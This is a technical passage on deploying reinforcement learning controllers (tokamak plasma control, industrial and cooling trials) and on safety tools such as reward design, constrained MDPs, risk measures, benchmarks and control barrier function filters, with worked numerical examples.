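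The policy was trained in NSFsim, a simulator that solves the Grad–Shafranov equation along with equations for the coil currents and for heat and particle transport in the plasma. The simulation also included a model of the choppers, the devices that set the coil voltages, because a chopper's output is not proportional to its command. A patch panel connects the coils to the power supplies. Operators sometimes rewire it between discharges, and each policy works with only one wiring arrangement.

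Each simulated run started from a plasma state taken from earlier DIII-D discharges and lasted at most one second. Subbotin and colleagues varied the starting coil currents by up to 100 A and added realistic noise to the sensor readings. They treated the plasma's temperature in two ways:

- For the first series of controllers, RL24, they drew the core temperature from a range of about 12 to 58 million °C. They simulated no external heating, so the plasma cooled during each run.
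- For the second series, RL25, they used measured temperature and density profiles, scaled them by a random factor of up to 4 and held them constant throughout the run.

Training used soft actor-critic with a privileged critic, which received exact sensor values and the true plasma boundary. This extra information made training about twice as fast and led to a higher reward. A policy needed about 500,000 steps of 1 ms on average, or a little over eight minutes of simulated plasma. Because the simulator is slow, this took up to a day on a cluster with 512 processor threads.

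The reward had three components, for errors in the boundary, the centre and the X-point. For an error of $d$ centimetres, each component is

$$r = \frac{2}{1 + 19^{d/8}},$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0.1 at 8 cm. The program combined the components in a weighted average that emphasises the lowest. With weights proportional to $e^{-5r}$, errors of 2 cm in the boundary, 1 cm in the centre and 6 cm in the X-point give a total of 0.26, whereas a plain average would give 0.55. The policy therefore gains little by improving the centre further while the X-point is far off. But the reward has no term for the wall. Moving the boundary 3 cm towards the wall costs exactly as much as moving it 3 cm away.

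The actor is a network with layers of 132, 256 and 18 units. On the machine, it reads the magnetic sensors and coil currents every 250 microseconds and sends each chopper a number between −10 and 10. That range corresponds to 0 to 100% of the supply voltage, so the policy cannot command more voltage than the supply provides.

The DIII-D control system lets the policy override the standard shape controller in the middle of a discharge. Subbotin and colleagues tested the policy in the last part of discharges to avoid disturbing other experiments, so the standard system had already formed the plasma. In the first test, the policy controlled the shape for 0.5 s with the fast vertical loop on. In the next test, shot 201382, they extended the interval to 3 s, three times the length of a training run. They also switched the vertical loop off partway through, and control did not get worse.

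### Errors, and a boundary that moved towards the wall

The RL25 controllers gave the best results. Subbotin and colleagues measured these controllers' errors over the last 100 ms of control in 11 discharges with the same target shape.

| Quantity | Error in most cases |
| --- | --- |
| Boundary, averaged around the plasma (the better of two controllers) | below 1.2 cm |
| Centre, horizontal | 0.25 cm |
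| Centre, vertical | 0.5 cm |
| X-point, horizontal | 0.4 cm |
| X-point, vertical | 4 cm |

They attribute the large vertical error at the X-point to the current near the plasma's edge, which affects the X-point's position and had not been covered properly in training. The measurement window also leaves out the period just after takeover, when errors are likely to be largest.

Shot 201382 had a more serious problem. The heating was stronger than in the reference discharge for that RL24 controller. The policy kept the plasma's centre on target, but the outer boundary moved much closer to the wall, and a monitor that tracked only the centre would not have detected this. Higher pressure had expanded the plasma, and the policy made the expansion worse by producing 15% less total coil current than in the reference discharge.

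The cause is probably that the RL24 controllers were trained on plasmas that cooled but on none that strong heating kept hot. Their shape errors stayed below 2 cm at low plasma pressure and grew as pressure increased. The RL25 controllers did not show this trend at the pressures Subbotin and colleagues tested. The change in training may explain the improvement, but the second series also used a different reference discharge and fewer sensors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that change.

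Subbotin and colleagues suggest that a future power plant should define a narrow range of normal operation and treat anything outside it as a failure that triggers machine protection. In shot 201382, such a rule would have had to include heating power or pressure, neither of which was an input to the policy.

### Missing sensors and a conventional baseline

In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, the same group (Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues, 2026) later trained a policy to follow changing target shapes with some of its sensors missing. During training, they switched the target every 0.25 s to a random one of 120 varied shapes chosen from past DIII-D discharges. They also disabled each magnetic sensor with a probability of 30% in each run.

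In simulation with 33 of 114 sensors disabled, matching real faults at DIII-D, the policy's average shape error was 4.1 cm. A policy trained for those faults reached 3.4 cm. A third policy, trained with 50% of the sensors disabled, averaged 3.9 cm but lost the diverted configuration altogether on some shapes. Average error alone would therefore have ranked it above the first policy, which was more reliable.

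Sorokin and colleagues then ran the 30% policy in two DIII-D discharges. They also compared it with isoflux, DIII-D's conventional shape controller, in a second simulator. The table gives average shape errors.

| Target | Policy, simulated | Isoflux, simulated | Policy, on DIII-D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed shape | 4.50 cm | 1.87 cm | 3.41 cm |
| X-point sweep, first phase | 3.42 cm | 2.73 cm | 2.58 cm |
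| X-point sweep, second phase | 3.73 cm | 2.65 cm | 3.16 cm |

Isoflux was more accurate in all three simulated comparisons. Engineers had tuned it for this operating point. Sorokin and colleagues see tolerance of missing sensors as their policy's main advantage. There is no comparable isoflux result from the real machine because isoflux had different targets there.

For the fixed shape, the X-point error was 2.76 cm in the second simulator and 6.91 cm on DIII-D. Sorokin and colleagues suspect that a constant offset in the real magnetic readings caused the larger error. The conventional reconstruction program has been calibrated to correct for such an offset, but the policy uses the raw readings, so removing the reconstruction stage may also have removed the correction. The plasma remained diverted in both discharges.

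### A comparison with PID on EXL-50U

EXL-50U, run by the Chinese company ENN, is a spherical tokamak, a compact design with a narrow central column. In a run of 251 discharges, 95 ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, and uncontrolled vertical movement caused 77% of those disruptions. To control this movement, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, trained a policy with PPO to set the voltage of the vertical control coil. The basic version of the policy used only the plasma's vertical displacement as input.

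They compared it in simulation with PID and LQR. The controllers were designed or trained for one discharge and tested on a model of another. The target rose by 50 mm, stayed there and returned to zero. The tracking score below is the integral of the absolute error multiplied by time, so late errors count more than early ones.

| Controller | Tracking score (10⁻⁵ m·s²) | Root-mean-square coil voltage |
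| --- | --- | --- |
| PID | 6.67 | 35.7 V |
| LQR | 96.07 | 37.7 V |
| LQR with integral term | 9.20 | 36.8 V |
| Policy | 14.14 | 24.4 V |
| Policy with integral term | 3.06 | 30.3 V |

The policy used about a third less voltage than PID but tracked worse, with twice PID's tracking score. With an integral term added, it tracked better than PID and still used less voltage, though the saving was smaller. Without that term, the plasma can settle a few millimetres off target if the real plant needs a slightly different command from the simulated one. The integral term removes this lasting offset, as it does in PID control. The simulated PID controller had a slower integral action than the one Xing and colleagues list for the real machine, which may have affected its score.

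The policy took control in more than ten discharges on the machine. For seven of them, Xing and colleagues compared the operational PID controller, which ran from 450 to 550 ms, with the policy, which ran from 550 to 650 ms. Both usually kept the average error between 1 and 5 mm, and the policy used less voltage in all seven. But PID always came first, so any steady change in the plasma between the two windows would have affected every comparison in the same direction. Alternating the order would have removed this problem.

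In one discharge the policy stayed in control until 750 ms. After 650 ms the plasma current started to fall, the plasma drifted from its target and its oscillations grew. The policy had trained on a plasma with different dynamics, and Xing and colleagues don't expect an integral term to be enough to fix this. They suggest more robust design methods or re-estimating the plant's parameters between or during discharges. At the end of each preset window, the machine returned to its normal control system.

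Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*, used a policy to control the plasma current and radial position. They ran more than ten discharges. In the longest one reported, the policy was in control for 650 ms, after a gradual 10 ms transition from PID. The average radial error was 5 mm, compared with 16 mm in one similar PID discharge. The average current error was almost the same, at 5.9 kA compared with 5.8 kA for PID, but the largest current error was higher, at 32 kA compared with 19 kA.

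PID controlled the vertical position throughout because the policy was too slow for that loop. The policy relied heavily on one pair of coils for radial control, and Guo and colleagues warn that this could reduce the margin for vertical stability in higher-performance plasmas. The policy also could not fully sustain diverted plasmas, because its training model treated the plasma as a rigid object that could not change shape. Guo and colleagues conclude that the machine needs a fallback PID controller and interlocks, which are automatic protections that act regardless of the controller, because the policy does not guarantee that the coils and plasma will stay within their operating limits.

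### Plans for SPARC and simulated start-ups

SPARC is a tokamak from the US company Commonwealth Fusion Systems, designed to produce more fusion power than it takes to sustain the plasma. Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) announced a partnership with the company, in which Google has invested. The partners plan to use the plasma simulator TORAX to search for good operating settings and to study policies that sweep the exhaust heat across the wall so that no spot gets too hot. They also mention using reinforcement learning to tune conventional controllers for individual pulses. Commonwealth Fusion Systems was already using TORAX daily. The announcement contains no control results from SPARC, which had not yet been switched on.

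Learned controllers can also be used to plan discharges on a computer. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, trained a policy to take a simulated plasma in the Chinese tokamak EAST from a small limited plasma to a full-size diverted one. In tests on 1,024 combinations of targets, the policy formed a diverted plasma in 86% and still held it at the end of the 1.2 s run in 58%. It held the plasma to the end in nearly three quarters of the runs with target currents of 200 to 300 kA, but in only 28% of those above 300 kA. Adishchev and colleagues think many of the high-current targets are impossible without external heating. They do not propose running this policy on the machine, where they say a conventional controller can perform better.

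### Distillation and cooling

Chemical columns and cooling plants change over minutes or hours, which gives operators time to notice a problem and lets trials run for weeks. Most of the published results come from the companies that developed or used the controllers.

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. In January and February 2022, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let a reinforcement learning program run part of one for 35 consecutive days. The algorithm, FKDPP (factorial kernel dynamic policy programming), adjusted valves that operators had previously set by hand, so manual control was the obvious fallback. It had to maintain product quality and a suitable liquid level while making good use of waste heat. ENEOS Materials, which took over the plant, adopted the system for regular use in 2023, and the companies reported about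 40% lower steam consumption than under manual control. The customer's decision to keep the system is some evidence that it works, but the 40% figure comes from the companies themselves. Because the baseline is manual control, the figure is also little guide to how the program would compare with a well-tuned model predictive controller (MPC).

In 2018, Google gave a learned controller direct control of cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes, the program predicted how different settings would affect energy use and picked the best combination that met its safety constraints. The local control system checked each command before carrying it out, and the program worked within a deliberately narrow operating range. Operators could return to conventional control at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%.

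In 2022, Google and DeepMind reported energy savings of about 9% and 13%, relative to existing controls, in follow-up trials at two commercial sites with the building equipment company Trane. These figures also come from the developers and their partner. The nearest independent check is Mulayim and colleagues' heating trial in Indiana, which had a month of data from one building. It found that the learned controller saved energy, but the 95% interval for the saving was wide enough to include all three of Google's figures.

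### How much a clean record proves

These trials are good evidence that learned controllers can work under the conditions tested. They are much weaker evidence about rare failures, mainly because the trials are so small. Suppose a policy completes 11 discharges without losing the plasma, and each discharge has the same independent chance $p$ of a failure. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{11}$, which stays above 5% until $p$ reaches 24%. So at 95% confidence, the policy could still fail in almost one discharge out of four. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 discharges would take about 3,000 discharges without a failure.

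Longer trials help only in proportion to their length. If failures occur at a constant average rate, 35 days without one are still compatible, at the same confidence level, with an average of one failure every 12 days. Ruling out an average of more than one failure a year would take three years without a failure.

Even these calculations are optimistic, because they assume that future conditions resemble those of the trial. The fusion experiments mostly used the steady middle or the end of a discharge, after a conventional controller had formed the plasma. On EXL-50U, tracking deteriorated within 100 ms once the current began to fall. On DIII-D, stronger heating moved the boundary. Repeating the original test many times would not have revealed either problem.

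A backup also changes what a trial measures. When a PID controller handles vertical stability, or an operator can take over a distillation column, a clean record reflects the policy and its backup together. To judge the policy itself, engineers need to know how often the backup intervened and what would have happened otherwise. A 35-day distillation trial could show the same steam savings with no interventions as with one every morning.

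## Rewards, constraints and what they leave unprotected

The reward for the DIII-D policy had no term for the plasma's distance from the wall. Training improves only what the reward measures, and it makes anything else worse if doing so raises the score.

### How engineers build a reward

A reward for a walking robot might have four terms:

$$r_k = w_1\, e^{-(v_k - v^{*})^2} - w_2 \lVert \tau_k \rVert^2 - w_3 \lVert u_k - u_{k-1} \rVert^2 - w_4\, n_k.$$

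The first term rewards tracking, which means keeping the speed $v_k$ close to the commanded speed $v^{*}$. The second penalizes joint torque $\tau_k$, a rough measure of energy use. The third penalizes abrupt changes in the command, and the fourth penalizes each of the $n_k$ contacts between the ground and a part of the robot other than its feet.

The weights determine how these quantities trade off against each other. With $w_1 = 1$, walking 0.5 m/s too slowly loses 0.22 points per step. If $w_4 = 0.1$, hitting the ground with both knees loses only 0.2. Other things being equal, the policy scores higher when the robot hits both knees on the ground than when it walks that slowly, although nobody intended this trade-off.

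*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated tasks for comparing safe learning methods, uses a simpler reward for a humanoid that has to walk under a low ceiling. At each step, the robot earns its forward speed plus 1, minus 0.01 times the squared size of the command. The constant 1 rewards staying up. A robot that stands still earns about 1 per step, and one that walks at 1 m/s earns almost 2. If a fall ends the run, a robot that usually falls before the halfway point when walking at that speed earns more by standing still.

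### High scores for the wrong behaviour

Engineers often add shaping terms, which reward steps towards the goal so that the program doesn't have to find it by luck. Suppose the cart earns 1 point for every metre it moves closer to its target at 9 m and loses nothing for moving away. Driving to the target and stopping earns 9 points. Driving to 8 m and then shuttling between 7 m and 8 m earns 8 points plus 1 more point for every round trip, without limit. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) describe the same loophole in vehicles that circle forever to collect a reward for progress.

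Subtracting reward when the robot moves away from the goal closes this loophole. A standard method is to choose a function $\Phi(x)$ that is higher nearer the goal and add $\gamma\Phi(x_{k+1}) - \Phi(x_k)$ to each reward. Over a long run, the discounted added terms cancel in pairs and leave only $-\Phi(x_0)$. This value is the same for every policy, so the added terms don't change which policy is best.

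Other faults appear only on the machine. The humanoid policy that landed on the edges of steps earned high scores because those edges held in the simulator. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists joint collisions, excessive torque and slipping feet among the problems of walking policies trained without constraints. It attributes them to the sim-to-real gap and the difficulty of understanding what a network has learned. If the torque term has too little weight, the gait could also wear out the motors.

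Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and found shaping terms in at least 13. One reward penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Another rewarded the car for staying near the centre of the track, and its developers admitted that this kept the car from taking the best line.

For nine of the reward functions, Knox and colleagues could compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashed a higher score.

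The other two still accepted very frequent crashes. If a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses $C$ points per crash, then driving scores better than parking whenever it crashes less than once every $C$ kilometres. A penalty of 100 points may look severe, but it accepts a crash every 100 km. Knox and colleagues ran a similar calculation on all nine rewards and compared the results with a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Even the strictest reward would have approved a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

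All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned the reward by trial and error. A reward tuned this way may suit one algorithm and one length of training, but produce different behaviour when either changes.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can automate reward tuning. Given a description of the task and the simulator's variables, a model writes the reward as program code. The training program can then train a policy with that reward and send the results back to the model, which revises the code. Eureka is a well-known system of this kind, and the title of its 2024 conference paper claims "human-level reward design". *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) applies the idea to control.

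This saves labour, but it is still trial and error. If the results returned to the model leave out knee strikes, the model gets no evidence that its reward needs a term for them. But *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of how developers train language models, warns that each added shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit, as the cart's progress term did.

Newer work focuses on checking the generated reward code. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) uses diagnostics to refine rewards for tasks with sparse success signals, and *RHyVE* (2026) treats each generated reward as a hypothesis to be verified. An engineer can also apply Knox and colleagues' tests without training anything, by describing a crash and a safe stop and checking which one the code scores higher.

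### Why a fixed penalty is a poor safety device

The obvious way to protect a limit is to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward for every step that violates it. Suppose the cart has a speed limit near the wall, and breaking it for an average of $z$ steps per run earns an extra $10\sqrt{z}$ points. The best policy maximises $10\sqrt{z} - \lambda z$, which gives $z = 25/\lambda^2$. It therefore breaks the limit for an average of 6.25 steps per run when the penalty is 2, one step per run when it is 5, and one step every four runs when it is 10.

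An engineer who wants at most one such step per run needs $\lambda = 5$, but must know the gain from speeding in advance to calculate this. The right value also changes with the rest of the reward. If a colleague later doubles the weight on arriving early, speeding earns $20\sqrt{z}$, and the same penalty of 5 results in four violating steps.

Tomilin and colleagues tested one fixed penalty on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. They gave each run a violation score, which counted or measured its violations, and called a policy safe if its average score stayed below 25. On the easiest level, the policy averaged 1.0 when a humanoid had to obey a speed limit and 150.8 when a small robot had to push a block past hazards. The policies were safe in half of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty.

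*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) reports a similar problem in a simulated power plant, where small fixed weights led to frequent temperature violations. But if the penalty is very large, a driving program may learn never to move, because every attempt to drive early in training ends in a crash. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

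### Constrained MDPs and the Lagrangian method

A constrained MDP separates safety from the reward. It adds a cost $c(x,u) \ge 0$ and a budget $d$, and asks for

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k c(x_k,u_k)\Big] \le d,$$

where $J_R$ is the expected return. (The cart examples below leave out the discount.) The engineer now chooses $d$, which has a physical meaning such as "one step per run above the speed limit", and leaves the penalty to the training program.

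The Lagrangian method treats the penalty as a second unknown, called the multiplier. The program looks for

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

by alternating between two steps. It improves the policy for the current $\lambda$, then measures the cost and updates

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned price of violation, which rises while the policy is over budget and can fall once the policy is cautious. PPO needs only small changes: a second critic estimates the cost advantage $A_C$, and the policy update uses $A_R - \lambda A_C$ in place of the reward advantage $A_R$.

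For the speeding cart with $d = 1$, the multiplier $\lambda$ should settle at 5. Starting from 2 with $\eta = 0.5$, it goes to 4.63, then 4.71, and then rises slowly. Every policy along the way is over budget. With $\eta = 1$, the first update takes $\lambda$ to 7.25, and the next policy uses less than half its budget.

This calculation assumes that the policy adapts fully after each update of the multiplier. In practice the policy lags, so the multiplier keeps rising while the policy is still changing. The policy then becomes too cautious, the multiplier falls, and the violations return. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) identifies the update as the integral part of a PID controller, since $\lambda$ accumulates past excesses over the budget. Adding the proportional and derivative parts damped the oscillation.

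*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls instability a widely recognised difficulty with a single Lagrange multiplier. It adds that using a network to set a different multiplier for each state makes the oscillation worse, partly because the network can spread high penalties from a hazard to nearby safe states. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces the PID rule with a controller that also estimates disturbances, but leaves tests on real robots to future work.

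### Limiting each update, or ending the run

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), from 2017, puts the budget into every policy update instead of waiting for a price to adjust. It chooses the change in weights $\Delta$ by solving

$$\max_\Delta\; g^\top \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C + b^\top \Delta \le d, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta \le \delta.$$

Here $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of the return and the cost, and the last condition limits how far the policy's behaviour can change in one update. If a policy with one adjustable weight has a cost of 0.9, a budget of 1 and a cost gradient of 2, the weight may rise by at most 0.05.

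However, the prediction is linear. If the true cost is $0.9 + 2\Delta + 40\Delta^2$, that step raises it to 1.1. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write in *Safety-Gymnasium* that CPO guarantees that the constraints are nearly satisfied at every iteration, but warn that its approximations can produce bad updates.

A simpler method for legged robots, Constraints as Terminations, randomly cuts off a run's future rewards when the robot breaks a limit. If the expected remaining reward is 50 points and the chance of termination is 20%, a violation reduces the expected reward by 10 points. The penalty grows with the remaining reward, so doubling all the rewards doubles the penalty. The method depends on the remaining reward being positive. If it is negative, ending the run avoids further losses, so training encourages the violation.

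According to *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), this approach works with unmodified PPO and adds almost no computation even with many constraints. Lagrangian methods for legged robots have needed a separate value function for each constraint, and their training becomes less stable as constraints are added.

### What an average budget permits

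Suppose the cart's budget is an average of one violating step per run. One policy breaks the limit for one step in every run. Another stays within the limit in 99 runs out of 100 and breaks it on all 100 steps of the remaining run. Both have $J_C = 1$, so both comply, and a Lagrangian method penalises them equally. If the limit is on speed and the excess is slight, the difference may not matter. If the limit is on the temperature of a motor that can withstand a tenth of a second of overload but not ten seconds, the second policy burns out a motor every hundred runs.

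Conditional value at risk (CVaR) tells them apart. At level $\alpha$, it is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. For a total cost $C$ per run, a program can compute it as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_\nu \Big\{ \nu + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, C - \nu)\big] \Big\}.$$

At the 1% level, the first policy has a CVaR of 1 and the second a CVaR of 100, so a CVaR limit of 1 would allow only the first. At the 10% level, the second policy's CVaR is only 10, because its bad runs are averaged with nine times as many clean ones.

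Estimating the tail takes a lot of data. Tomilin and colleagues evaluate a policy with 128 test runs, and the second policy has a 28% chance of showing no violations in that many runs.

*Saute RL* (2022) reports averages and tails for a simulated car that must reach goals while avoiding hazards. The 99th percentile in the table is the cost that only one run in a hundred exceeds.

| Method | Average cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
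| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No constraint | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| Lagrangian | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| PID Lagrangian | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| CVaR Lagrangian | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The PID version had a lower average cost than CPO, but its worst runs were worse. The CVaR version kept at least 90% of runs free of violations, yet one run in a hundred still had a cost of 39 or more. Sauté, the paper's own method, adds the remaining budget to the state so that the policy can become more careful as the budget runs out. It did best in this comparison and lost little task reward, but in Tomilin and colleagues' benchmark it was safe in only a quarter of cases and very sensitive to its settings.

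A better risk measure doesn't correct a badly chosen cost. If every violating step has a cost of 1, a graze and a full-speed collision count the same when each lasts one step. The estimate of $J_C$ also applies only to the plant and conditions in training, so it doesn't cover worn brakes or an attacker who tampers with the sensors.

### What the benchmarks found

OpenAI's Safety Gym, released in 2019, made hazard avoidance by simulated robots a standard test, usually with a safety-cost limit of 25 per run. Ji and colleagues expanded it into Safety-Gymnasium. On its speed-limit tasks, PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier reduced the safety cost by 98% and the reward by 45% compared with plain PPO. Navigation was harder, and by Ji and colleagues' figures the same method finished over the limit on 6 of 20 tasks and CPO on 12 of 20, despite CPO's guarantee. The safety cost oscillated less under CPO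 during training, and the PID version of the multiplier spent less time far over the limit than the plain one. The *GUARD* benchmark (2023) also ranks Lagrangian methods as the safest overall and finds that CPO-type methods keep the reward high but are less safe, particularly on robots with many joints.

Tomilin and colleagues trained each method for 500 million steps, ten times per task. The table shows how often the average cost stayed below 25 across all 24 cases. It also shows results for the hardest version of a task in which a small robot drives to goals between hazards. P3O increases its penalty whenever the policy is over budget, and FOCOPS, like CPO, limits how much each update can change the policy.

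| Method | Within budget, all cases | Reward, goal task | Cost, goal task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, no constraint | 12% | 25.7 | 192.7 |
| PPO, fixed penalty | 50% | 14.8 | 87.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 79% | 8.6 | 26.0 |
| P3O | 71% | 56.0 | 23.5 |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 63.6 | 26.6 |

PPO-Lagrangian has the best safety record, but some of its safe policies are useless. On the hardest version of a task in which a six-legged robot must walk without using certain feet, it stayed within the safety budget but earned a reward of 0.0.

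Much of the reward that these methods appear to give up for safety is lost through poor training. On the goal task, P3O stayed within the same budget and earned eight times as much reward. On the easiest block-pushing task, changing PPO's clipping parameter from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward from 25 to 81 at almost the same safety cost.

A method can also violate its constraint many times during training and still finish with a low cost. On the humanoid speed-limit task, three of the four methods that Tomilin and colleagues tracked exceeded the budget during training, though all four finished within it. P3O's average excess over the whole of training was larger than the budget itself. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) considers these methods unsuitable for learning on a real robot because of such violations. Safe exploration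 methods such as ActSafe and SOOPER aim to prevent violations during training.

Lagrangian methods also have trouble with stricter budgets. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) set the budget to 0 instead of the usual 25, and these methods no longer earned a reasonable reward. The paper attributes this to unstable training. The update rule may be one reason. Costs are never negative, so with $d = 0$ the multiplier can rise but never fall, and a few early accidents leave a permanently high penalty.

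### Real robots and the case for soft constraints

Wang and colleagues tested a constrained walking policy on a six-legged robot outdoors, including on snow-covered slopes and stairs, and report that it crossed the terrain safely. In their system, an optimiser tracks the policy's commands under hard and soft constraints. Because the optimiser can impose these constraints during training or deployment, the result supports the combined system but doesn't show how much the training contributed.

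*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) cites a comparison for four-legged robots in which separating constraints from rewards simplified training and improved transfer to the physical robot. The paper describes constrained training on humanoid hardware as an open challenge.

Schoellig and colleagues class the limits in a constrained MDP as soft constraints, which the evidence supports, but still include them among the safety tools for learned policies. There are good practical reasons to use them. The program estimates $J_C$ from trials, just as it estimates the return, so it needs no equations for the plant. Engineers can therefore use the approach on robots with many joints and frequent contacts, where a proof may not be feasible. Tomilin and colleagues' humanoid, for example, has 17 commands and 376 observations. Engineers can also state limits in newton metres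 or metres per second, which are easier to set and check than reward weights.

*Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) gives another reason. A simulator can cap torque, but it can't cap the force the ground exerts on a foot. Only the policy can keep that force low, by learning to step more gently.

Soft constraints also reduce how often a filter must later correct unsafe commands. On Safety-Gymnasium's speed-limit task for a four-legged robot, the average cost per run was about 958 for plain PPO and 5.5 for PPO-Lagrangian. If each unit is one step above the limit, a filter would have to correct plain PPO on almost every step of a 1,000-step run, and PPO-Lagrangian on five or six.

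## Filters that correct unsafe actions

Constrained training makes violations rarer, but the finished policy can still issue a command that sends the cart into the wall. A safety filter is a program between the policy and the actuators that checks each command before the machine carries it out. If the proposed command $u_{\text{des}}$ keeps the plant in its safe set $S$, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise the filter looks for the nearest command that does:

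$$u^\star = \arg\min_{u}\,(u - u_{\text{des}})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x_k, u) \in S, \quad |u| \le 2.$$

Engineers can retrain the policy without changing the filter, because the filter does not depend on how the policy works. The filter still needs the safe set, and finding that set is usually the hard part.

### The safe set of the cart

A cart that moves towards the wall at speed $v$ and brakes at 2 m/s² stops after $v/2$ seconds. Its average speed on the way is $v/2$, so it travels $v^2/4$ metres. It can therefore stop in time exactly when

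$$p + \frac{v^2}{4} \le 10.$$

A cart moving toward the wall at 4 m/s may be at any position up to 6 m, and at 6 m/s only up to 1 m. A cart that is standing still or rolling away from the wall only has to satisfy $p \le 10$.

Under full braking, the sum $p + v^2/4$ stays constant, because every metre the cart covers shortens its stopping distance by a metre. A cart inside the set can therefore always stay inside. No larger set would work, since from any state outside this one the cart hits the wall whatever the controller does.

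For most plants, the motion is harder to solve. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, describe a simpler check for sets with a smooth boundary. At every point of the boundary, at least one permitted command must move the plant along the boundary or back inside. This check considers single states instead of all possible trajectories. On the cart's boundary, full braking is the only command that passes.

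### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function (CBF) is a function $h(x)$ that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the cart approaching the wall, a natural choice is

$$h = 10 - p - \frac{v^2}{4},$$

which is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. The filter then limits how fast this margin may shrink:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h.$$

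With $\alpha = 1$, a margin of 2 m may shrink at no more than 2 m/s, and a margin of 10 cm at no more than 10 cm/s, so the margin can approach zero but never become negative.

Since $dp/dt = v$ and $dv/dt = u$, the rate of change is $dh/dt = -v - vu/2$. Substituting this and solving for the command gives

$$u \le \frac{2h}{v} - 2.$$

At $p = 5$ and $v = 3$, the margin is $10 - 5 - 2.25 = 2.75$ m and the upper limit on acceleration is about −0.17 m/s². The filter replaces a policy command of +1 m/s² with −0.17 m/s² but leaves a command of −1 m/s² unchanged.

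The constant $\alpha$ determines how early the filter acts. With $\alpha = 5$, the limit in the same state would be 7.2 m/s², which is more than the motor can deliver, so the filter would not change the policy's actions until the cart was closer to the wall, and would then brake harder.

The limit never falls below −2 m/s² while $h \ge 0$, so the brakes can always provide the deceleration the filter requires. Some plausible functions lack this property. With $h = 10 - p - v/2$ and $\alpha = 1$, the condition at 6 m and 4 m/s would require −4 m/s². Wang and colleagues note that limits on the command complicate the design of CBFs. When the command enters the plant's equations linearly, though, the filter needs little computation. According to Schoellig and colleagues, it only has to solve a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem, at each step.

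All this assumes that the brakes deliver 2 m/s². Suppose worn brakes deliver only 1.5 m/s². At $p = 6$ and $v = 4$ the margin is zero, so the filter accepts the state and applies full braking. But the cart needs 5.33 m to stop, which would take it to 11.33 m, so it hits the wall at 2 m/s.

At lower speeds, the early correction happens to make up for the worn brakes. At 3 m/s, the filter requires braking harder than 1.5 m/s² only within 3 m of the wall, and worn brakes can stop the cart in exactly that distance. At 4 m/s, it requires this only within 5 m, but the cart needs 5.33 m to stop with worn brakes. An engineer who expects worn brakes should not rely on the early correction. A filter built on the safe set for brakes of 1.5 m/s², $p + v^2/3 \le 10$, protects the cart at every speed.

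### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi (HJ) reachability finds the largest safe set by computation. Let $l(x)$ be the distance to the limit, which for the cart is $10 - p$. The program starts with $V_0 = l$ and repeats

$$V_{j+1}(x) = \min\Big\{\,l(x),\ \max_{u} V_j\big(f(x,u)\big)\Big\}$$

for every state. After $j$ rounds, $V_j(x)$ is the closest the plant comes to the limit in the next $j$ steps if the controller does its best to avoid it.

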